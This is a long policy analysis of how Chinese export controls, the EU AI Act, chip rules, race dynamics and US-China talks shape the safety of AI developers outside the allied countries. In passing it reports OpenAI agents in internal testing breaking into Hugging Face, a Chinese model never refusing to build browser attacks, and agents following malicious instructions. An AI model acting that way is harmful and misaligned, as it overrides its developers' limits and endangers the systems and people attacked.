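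The bans and licences are still proposals. The public could comment until November 15. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on December 3, described the changes as proposed, and no final catalogue appears to have been published by then. A Chinese company that published the weights of a dangerous model in early December 2026 would therefore have broken no rule in this catalogue revision, provided it had registered.

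### How developers responded

Around the time of the announcement, Alibaba released a closed Qwen flagship, Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Tencent limited Hy4 in November. Tencent released Hy4 on November 4 after filtering material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of its training data, and said it had limited the remaining cybersecurity data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent planned to publish Hy4's weights and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, within days.

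These decisions may not have followed the government's proposal, although Ding and Anderson present them that way. Hy4 came out only 19 days after Announcement 48, which is very little time to choose new training data, train a large model on it and test the result. Moonshot's decision may also have come before October 16.

But the companies could have known about the revision in advance. According to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, the state-linked account said officials had begun work on it in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading AI firms. Two Beijing lawyers told the account that the authorities had adjusted some of the AI entries since an early version and taken up several of the companies' concerns. A company that saw a ban on malicious-code technology in the early version would have had months to prepare.

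Alibaba's decision is the hardest to interpret, because the company gave no public reason and had already kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in 2025. It could just want customers to pay for its best model. Under the draft rules, selling access is not an export, but open release gets an automatic licence, so the rules would add only a small incentive to stay closed.

Tencent's decision looks more like a response to risk. Filtering out penetration testing makes a model less useful to security companies, so Tencent gave up something that paying customers want. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough for people to do real harm with them. Tencent may also have wanted to please regulators or avoid the kind of publicity DeepSeek received after the CrowdStrike report. No rule then in force required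 any of the three companies to do this.

### Safety or strategic control?

The Ministry of Commerce presents the AI controls as a safety measure that will help keep AI under human control. It says terrorists or other hostile groups could use the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure, which would threaten the security of China and of humanity. The bans on malicious code and on techniques for making pathogens more dangerous fit this explanation well, since neither protects an important Chinese industry. Officials also started work on the controls before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the concern seems to have predated the worst publicity.

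Most of the other AI entries look more like an attempt to keep valuable technology in China. Chip designs and software for large clusters help a rival build AI, but nobody can use them directly in an attack. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said one purpose of the catalogue was to stop core technologies from leaving the country. ChinaTalk says the controls on frontier models, chips and clusters are mainly about intellectual property. It says earlier revisions mostly covered fields such as rare earths and batteries, where China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries.

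The rule on foreign control of Chinese technology has a similar history. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese company that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new system, such a sale would need registration now and could need an export licence later. In KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia gives another strategic explanation, that the proposal responds to Western countries' own demands for control over key technologies.

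Political control seems to explain a few more entries. The draft would require licences for some voice recognition technology and for translation software for China's minority languages. It would also ban the export of models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive class of data. These entries protect state secrets and surveillance tools, and have little to do with biological attacks or AI systems that escape control.

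The draft most likely makes an exception for open weights, licensing them automatically, because Beijing wants foreign developers to keep building on Chinese models. Neither safety nor strategic control explains the exception. A government worried mainly about misuse would review a powerful model before everybody could download it, and one worried mainly about losing its technology would not license it automatically. All three aims probably had supporters among the ministries and companies that worked on the draft. China's leaders may not see safety and strategic control as competing, since Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was part of national security.

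The final catalogue and the ministry's first decisions under it will give better evidence of which aim matters most.

| Evidence | If preventing catastrophe matters most | If keeping technology matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for licensing open weights | Tests of hacking and biological abilities | Size, ranking or commercial value |
| First model the ministry holds back | A dangerous one, even if it is not a leader | A leading one, even if its dangers are small |
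| Rules inside China | The same models face tests and limits at home | Companies can use them freely at home |
| Installation on foreign servers | Allowed where the customer controls access | Refused to rivals whatever their controls |

The third row is probably the most informative. A model that can shut down a foreign power station could also shut down a Chinese one, so a government that feared the model itself would restrict it at home too. An export ban alone is consistent with either explanation. Secrecy about test results would not prove much, because a government can have safety reasons for hiding details of an attack.

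For people outside China, the effect of the controls may matter more than the reasons for them. If the ministry kept the weights of a strong hacking model in China to protect a strategic asset, foreign criminals would not get them, but hackers working for the Chinese state still could. UK AISI and CAISI would also lose their best way of examining the model, which is to download the weights and test them without needing the developer's permission.

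## Do allied-only rules change what outside developers do?

The worked example of residual risk assumed that outside developers contribute 1.5 points a year regardless of the allied rules. In practice, the rules could raise or lower that figure. European law applies to Chinese companies that supply models in Europe, and companies copy one another's precautions. But strict rules could send users to less restricted models, and a careless rival gives allied developers a reason to relax their own precautions. In the example, outside risk would have to more than triple, to 4.7 points, to cancel the 3.2 points that the allied rules removed.

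### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever it is based. Supplying a model for free can count as placing it on the market, so a Chinese developer that publishes weights for Europeans to download may be covered. Every provider must write technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

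Under the EU AI Act, providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). A company can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

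The European threshold of 10²⁵ calculations covers some Chinese models and misses others. The largest known in October 2026 had used about 2 × 10²⁵, twice the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 probably fell well short. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters active at one time (37 billion for V3) and by the number of training tokens (14.8 trillion), which gives about 3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold.

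Open-weight developers whose licence meets certain conditions can skip some of the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes the weights of a very large model is still legally required to test it.

The act has two gaps that matter for catastrophic risk. First, under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an open model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes too little computing to count as significant. Second, Zhang (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, notes that the act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out research and development before a model reaches the market. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so it is debatable whether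 the act's duties applied to them.

The duties began in August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, and that it is building secure facilities to test models itself.

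The Commission used these powers within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks with the Commission's AI Office.

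Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that several Chinese companies were among the recipients. She did not name them, and it is unclear from press accounts whether they received the safety questions, the copyright questions or both. This matters because asking about safeguards could uncover a dangerous model, while asking about training data would mainly help authors and publishers.

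Accounts also differ on how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding and dates them to August 29. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first ones to August 24 and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". By October the Commission was reviewing replies but had published none, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese provider complies with the safety rules.

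The Commission also has a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they meet the law. It includes a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed it. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. A company can comply without signing, but it must show in some other way that its precautions are adequate.

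A Chinese developer that wants European customers has a reason to comply with European rules. If it changes how it trains its model, people outside Europe benefit too, since training a separate version for one market would rarely be profitable. But it can switch on filters on its servers for European users only.

A developer can also leave the regulated market. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model released in November 2024, did not permit use in the European Union. This limits Tencent's legal exposure but does almost nothing to prevent misuse. The European Commission's power to recall a model could make it hard for a European bank to use, but a recall would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

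### Imitation and customers

Companies sometimes adopt a rival's precautions even when no law requires it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this a "race to the top". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press can have a similar effect.

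Amodei has an interest in believing this, since it is how he justifies building powerful models at all. But some evidence from allied developers supports it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Gomes cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that the number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025.

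The recruitment mechanism is probably much weaker between the United States and China because it depends on companies competing for the same people. An engineer who picks Anthropic over OpenAI puts no pressure on DeepSeek. Published work spreads more easily, since Chinese developers already follow American research closely and could copy a testing method or a way of training refusals with little effort. Z.ai's two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights resembled the staged releases of American companies, although Z.ai may have had its own reasons.

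Large customers can also ask for precautions. The AI Act entitles a European business that builds on a general-purpose model to information about it, which gives the developer a reason to produce that information. Zhang, a lawyer, advises Chinese companies to build legal compliance into the whole training process and treat it as a competitive strength. This advice is evidence that people in China are discussing the European rules, but not that companies follow them.

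Customers mostly pay for safety that protects them. A bank wants a model that will not leak its records or obey instructions hidden in an email, but it gains little if the model refuses to help a stranger attack a power station. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. In CAISI's tests, it resisted public hijacking attacks but never refused to build attacks on Chrome. Customer pressure might therefore make Chinese models more reliable without doing much to prevent catastrophic misuse.

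Customer pressure also works only on companies that need the customer. Roughly 70 percent of modified models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Many of the people who built them downloaded the weights for free and never signed a contract with the Chinese developer, so they have little to bargain with.

### Users who move to less restricted models

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to models can make people less safe, which he calls the "open-weight paradox". Most countries lack the chips to train a leading model. If their companies and governments cannot get open models through approved channels, he expects people to use AI through informal channels and depend more on foreign cloud companies, and some to move to providers outside Western rules. Activity that somebody could have audited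 would then move to places where nobody audits it.

His evidence for displacement is indirect. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is good evidence that people ignore inconvenient rules, but it doesn't show that a safety rule led anyone to use a Chinese model. His other main example, chip smuggling, concerns hardware.

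Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 during the July attack is the best single example of a user turning to a Chinese model because American models refused to help. Refusals of routine biology tasks give scientists a similar reason to switch. But most users of Chinese models probably choose them because they are cheap and easy to modify, and would do so even if American models never refused anything.

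The harm from displacement depends on who switches. If a biologist with a legitimate project switches to Qwen, the immediate risk hardly changes, though an allied company loses a customer and some ability to notice misuse. The calculation of how much harm moves to a substitute covers people who switch in order to attack somebody. Legitimate users matter more for later risk, because their money and improvements help the less restricted developer build its next model.

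Open weights bring in little money directly, which limits this effect. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, concludes that tighter American rules would reduce American companies' revenue, but the money would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. Some customers would wait, and others could use an older American model.

Gomes distinguishes restricting open models on its own from restricting them while offering an alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud servers. Offering an alternative keeps more people where auditing is possible, although those who want to avoid oversight will still leave. He prefers releasing weights widely and building safeguards into the chips that run them. That would take years, because chips without such safeguards would stay in use.

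An easier step for allied developers is to refuse fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI is trying to do this for security work with Daybreak. A hospital that can get help from an allied model during a cyberattack doesn't need to look for a less restricted one.

### Conditions in allied companies' own frameworks

Outside developers can also change what allied developers do. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

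The clause follows the logic of marginal risk, and its conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly. But being more protective than a rival requires little when the rival's safeguards barely work. The clause therefore depends mostly on the promise not to add meaningful risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether a change would do so.

If each company applies such clauses on its own, standards could fall step by step. Suppose an outside developer has safeguards of 0.2 on the earlier scale and three allied developers start at 0.9. The first drops to 0.7, citing the outside developer. The second drops to 0.6, since attackers now have two easier options, and the third follows. Each can claim that its own change added little risk. OpenAI's public-notice requirement would help people outside the companies see this happening, provided the other companies gave notice too.

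Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are close together, an American rival could deny Anthropic that lead even without Chinese competition.

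This makes the company's caution depend on its lead. That is a reasonable position, because if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, only the careless one may be left building AI. But a promise to pause when comfortably ahead is weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to skip precautions. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, a condition much harder to meet than inadequate safeguards on one model.

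### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied this problem in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Their model has the following steps:

1. Each team has a capability x, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
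3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s finishes first.
4. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The term e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by dropping just below s − Δ. The follower gets about s − Δ if it does this and (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking pays when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, or when s is greater than Δ/e. The safest level at which the leader can expect to stay in front is therefore:

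s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity (e) at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. A lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. At that same lead, halving enmity to 0.25 would double the safety level to 0.4 without making either team less capable.

More teams usually make the race closer. The average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is μ/(n + 1). If μ and e are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Knowing teams' capabilities can also increase the risk. Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, all choose a safety level of μ/(ne), and the chance of disaster with two teams falls to 50 percent. A team that does not know it is behind has less reason to gamble on catching up. Public estimates of the capability lag, such as CAISI's, could therefore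 increase the pressure to gamble as well as inform policy.

Allied rules help first by ending the race inside the alliance. Suppose two allied companies are 0.05 apart, an outside developer is 0.3 behind the leader, and e is 0.5. Without a rule, competition between the two allied companies lowers their safety level to 0.1. If a common rule stops them from undercutting each other, only the outsider's position limits their safety level, and they can maintain 0.6. The chance of disaster falls from 90 percent to 40 percent, even if the outsider doesn't agree to the rule.

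A rule that requires more safety than the lead can support has less predictable effects. The next table treats the alliance as one team and shows the chance of disaster with and without a rule requiring a safety level of at least 0.8, again with e at 0.5. A rival that "reacts" cuts its precautions only as far as it must to win. A careless rival keeps its safety level at 0.2 whatever the alliance does.

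| Alliance's lead | Rival reacts, no rule | Rival reacts, rule of 0.8 | Careless rival, no rule | Careless rival, rule of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

An alliance that is far enough ahead can keep the rule and still win against either kind of rival. One that is barely ahead will lose the race if it keeps the rule. Against a rival that reacts, losing can still be the safer result, because the rival no longer has to cut its safety to almost nothing to win. At e = 0.5, the alliance would prefer this outcome, with a payoff of 0.35 instead of 0.20. At e = 1, it would get nothing from a rival's safe victory and would refuse the rule. Unless its lead is larger than 0.6, an alliance that keeps the rule against a careless rival loses to the team most likely to cause a disaster.

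So it matters why an outside developer is careless. DeepSeek released a new model without fixing a publicly known jailbreak that had worked on the previous one. Fixing it would hardly have slowed the company down, so pressure from American rivals is a poor explanation. Moonshot and Tencent, by contrast, gave up some capability to make their models less dangerous, which a developer that was completely careless or cared only about speed would not do.

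The model is also harsher than reality in some respects. It has a single race, after which the winner's system decides everything, and each team chooses its precautions once. Real companies release new models every few months and can correct mistakes. The four-to-eight-month lag also cannot be converted into a value of Δ. The model can indicate the direction of the incentives but cannot provide a forecast.

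### The dispute over pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He argued that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Under his plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would next agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

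The second step is an allied-only rule, and Amodei attached conditions to protect the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres. He also wanted action against distillation. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that he told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

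Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected the idea on September 14. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that he called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". In the racing model, his position is close to an enmity of 1.

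Beijing rejected the plan for the opposite reason. The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. China Daily described the proposal as a bid for profit. Yet China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI the day after Amodei's. He was particularly concerned about hostile forces using AI against China's political system and critical infrastructure.

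Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. The statements fit her view well. Amodei's essay combined a safety proposal with a request to hold China back, and Chinese officials responded mostly to the request. Their response therefore doesn't show how they would react to a slowdown without new restrictions on China.

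The response to the essay shows that an allied proposal can change allied companies faster than it changes others. Within three weeks, OpenAI had matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, and six companies had signed the White House accord. The Chinese limits on cyber capabilities in October and November are harder to connect to the essay, because China was already preparing domestic rules.

The claim that China would continue at full speed is also less certain than both governments' statements imply. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese developers gain from following American ones closely. They distill American models, buy training material after its price has fallen, and use methods that others have already proved. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of that help.

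ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese companies. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months, leaving roughly the seven-month gap that Epoch AI measures. Evidence on distillation is scarce, so the 6.5-month estimate could be far off.

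If Chinese companies advance partly by copying American work, rules that slow American companies would slow them too. Suppose the American lead is seven months and American companies work at half speed for a year, making six months of normal progress. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead falls to one month. If having less to copy slows them by a quarter, they make nine months of progress and the lead falls to four months. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that with limits on computing or automated research, the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it.

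Delaying releases would do less to help Chinese developers catch up. A company that tests a finished model for an extra six months still has the model, while Chinese developers wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk expects the real gap to hold or widen. But delaying releases protects the public only from dangers that arise after release. The Hugging Face attack came from models inside a company, and a longer delay would not help prevent another.

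Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, proposed a more specific limit, requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median delay of about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

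These delays fit inside a seven-month lead, even if Chinese companies do not slow down at all. Lifland objects that they are far too short. He thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and no estimate gives the United States a lead that long. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

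## What can allied governments do about developers they do not govern?

Allied governments can't order Moonshot or DeepSeek to test a model before releasing it. They can try to slow these developers down, reach agreements with the Chinese government, share safety methods, or protect the public against misuse of any model. The table lists what each strategy assumes.

| Strategy | Main tools | Model it relies on | What has to go right |
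|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Chip controls, sanctions, bans on models | Weakest link: keep the careless developer's models too weak to be dangerous | The developer finds no other way to advance |
| Include | Talks, joint rules, shared institutions | Weakest link: get the careless developer to take more care | China agrees to rules and enforces them |
| Help | Shared tests and safety methods | Best shot for making the discovery, weakest link for using it | Developers want to use what they receive |
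| Defend | Early access, patches, biosecurity | Best shot for finding a fix, weaker link for installing it | Hospitals, utilities and laboratories act in time |

### Restricting chips, companies and models

Allied governments can use restrictions to make outside developers less capable, on the assumption that they can't make those developers more careful. A careless developer does little harm if its models can't help with a catastrophic attack. Restrictions also protect the American lead, which matters most for loss of control because that risk depends largely on the leading developer.

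CNAS makes a broad case for treating Chinese AI as a security threat. It argues that the Communist Party can use Chinese models directly, for example in spying or military operations, and that their spread makes other countries dependent on China even if Beijing does nothing. It also cites a CAISI finding that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. If CNAS is right about the party's role, better safeguards would remove only part of the danger.

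The CNAS report makes six recommendations, none of which is a ban or a sanction. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release and to write testing guidance for cloud companies that host such models. It also proposes classified testing at the Energy Department and monthly meetings with a core group of allies. These measures would mostly help governments and businesses understand the risks they face, which is also useful for defence.

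CNAS wrote in June that no Chinese AI developer had faced American sanctions of any kind since 2024. The claim seems to leave out export-control listings. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send the company American technology. The listing may have slowed Z.ai down, but it did not keep the company away from the frontier. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026.

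Chip controls reach further because every developer needs computing power. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import the best American chips could often rent them in a data centre in another country. On November 16 the Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies with a Chinese parent and those from other countries under American arms embargoes. It can apply to chips already installed in a data centre.

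The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. This equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By a rough calculation, 750 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek V3 in just under four months. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the format developers commonly use for training, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that, so 750 chips would do about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second. DeepSeek V3 probably took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Training the largest Chinese model known in October 2026 would take more than two years on the same chips.

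The rule therefore makes the largest training runs harder but still allows smaller ones. A company could also rent from several data centres that each stay below the limit, because the rule adds up capacity only within one site or across linked sites. That would be a poor way to train one large model, but it would work for running a finished model or many small experiments.

Enforcement depends on suppliers and data centres knowing their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a customer that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre refuses to explain who its customers are, the government presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The Commerce Department will decide applications case by case, so the rule's effect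 depends partly on how many it approves.

The rule may not survive unchanged. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests it doubted the authority already existed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, a sign of disagreement inside the government.

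Chip restrictions also burden allies. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, though American companies that report regularly are exempt. Singapore belongs to the international network that develops shared testing practices, so the United States is asking a partner in safety work to accept new limits on its data centres.

China can retaliate too. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week as the rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November.

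Chip controls fail if Chinese companies can make good enough chips themselves. President Trump said on November 20 that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, "they'll make them themselves" (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they can buy with a licence, because they were building their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, blocking the H200 itself would do China little harm now, and the controls on better chips and rented computing matter more.

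The US government has also tried to restrict what Chinese developers learn from American models. In April 2026 the White House announced measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Better protection against distillation could slow Chinese companies without affecting chip sales in other countries, but it would not change the models they have already trained.

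A ban on Chinese models would restrict users rather than developers. It could keep models with hidden flaws out of hospitals and ministries, and it would reduce the leverage that CNAS worries about. But it would be expensive. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* reports that Chinese models' share of the text American firms processed through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, rose from 1.2 percent in December 2024 to 58 percent in July 2026. OpenRouter is only one part of the market, and its customers probably care more about price than most. Still, Chinese open-weight models cost 60 to 90 percent less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed ones, so a ban would raise costs for many businesses.

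Criminals and foreign intelligence services would ignore a ban on these developers' models. Downloaded weights stay in use, and blocking a website does little to stop new downloads. China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41 percent of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies, according to Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper in The Wire China. A ban therefore protects law-abiding organisations from models they would have used themselves, but does almost nothing to protect them from models that attackers use.

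### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Allied governments can include outside developers by persuading those developers' government to accept common rules. If this works, it directly raises the safety standards of the weakest developer. So far, talks between the two governments have dealt mostly with how they behave towards each other.

The first result came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed AI "guardrails", but The Next Web found that neither government had said on the record what the guardrails would cover.

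In Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to more concrete measures: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue in September. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officials from the two defence ministries met to discuss this in Washington on November 2 and 3.

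An incident channel could reduce the risk of war, which rules for developers hardly affect. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites researcher Christopher LaRoche's example of AI agents like OpenAI's breaking into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. The government whose infrastructure was breached might take this for a deliberate attack, and it is unclear how anyone would reassure it. A quick, believable explanation through such a channel could prevent retaliation.

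But a channel is useful only if both sides know when to use it and somebody answers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would call for using the channel or what notice was required. In a discouraging military precedent, China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

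*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, suggests a definition of a reportable incident that the two governments could use. It would cover theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards and serious loss of control, and reports would be due within about 72 hours. The July attack on Hugging Face would clearly count. The ARTEX campaign would be more awkward, because China would have to report on hackers who may have been working in its own interest. A 72-hour deadline is also too slow for a crisis between states.

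### What the Shenzhen meeting settled

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to China's account, the talks were "positive and constructive", and the two sides would cooperate more on AI and write an action plan for a stable relationship. The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough, and the White House had not published its own account when that report appeared.

American officials made larger claims after they returned home. On November 20 Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when the two governments would negotiate them. This was only a promise to negotiate, but it was still a change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win.

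Bessent described a more specific agreement on military AI, but his wording varied. In one sentence, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In another, they need only be involved before a "major military operation", which would leave many smaller decisions to machines. Both versions go beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Udinmwen noted on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

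None of this obliges DeepSeek or Moonshot to do anything. The item most relevant to developers came before the summit, when Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. UDN reported that both governments had confirmed the next dialogue for November 27. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, but he said Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead.

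### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own venue, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Xi launched it in Shanghai in July 2026, at the conference where Moonshot presented Kimi K3. He called AI an "international public good" and offered developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. The UN secretary-general attended the founding ceremony.

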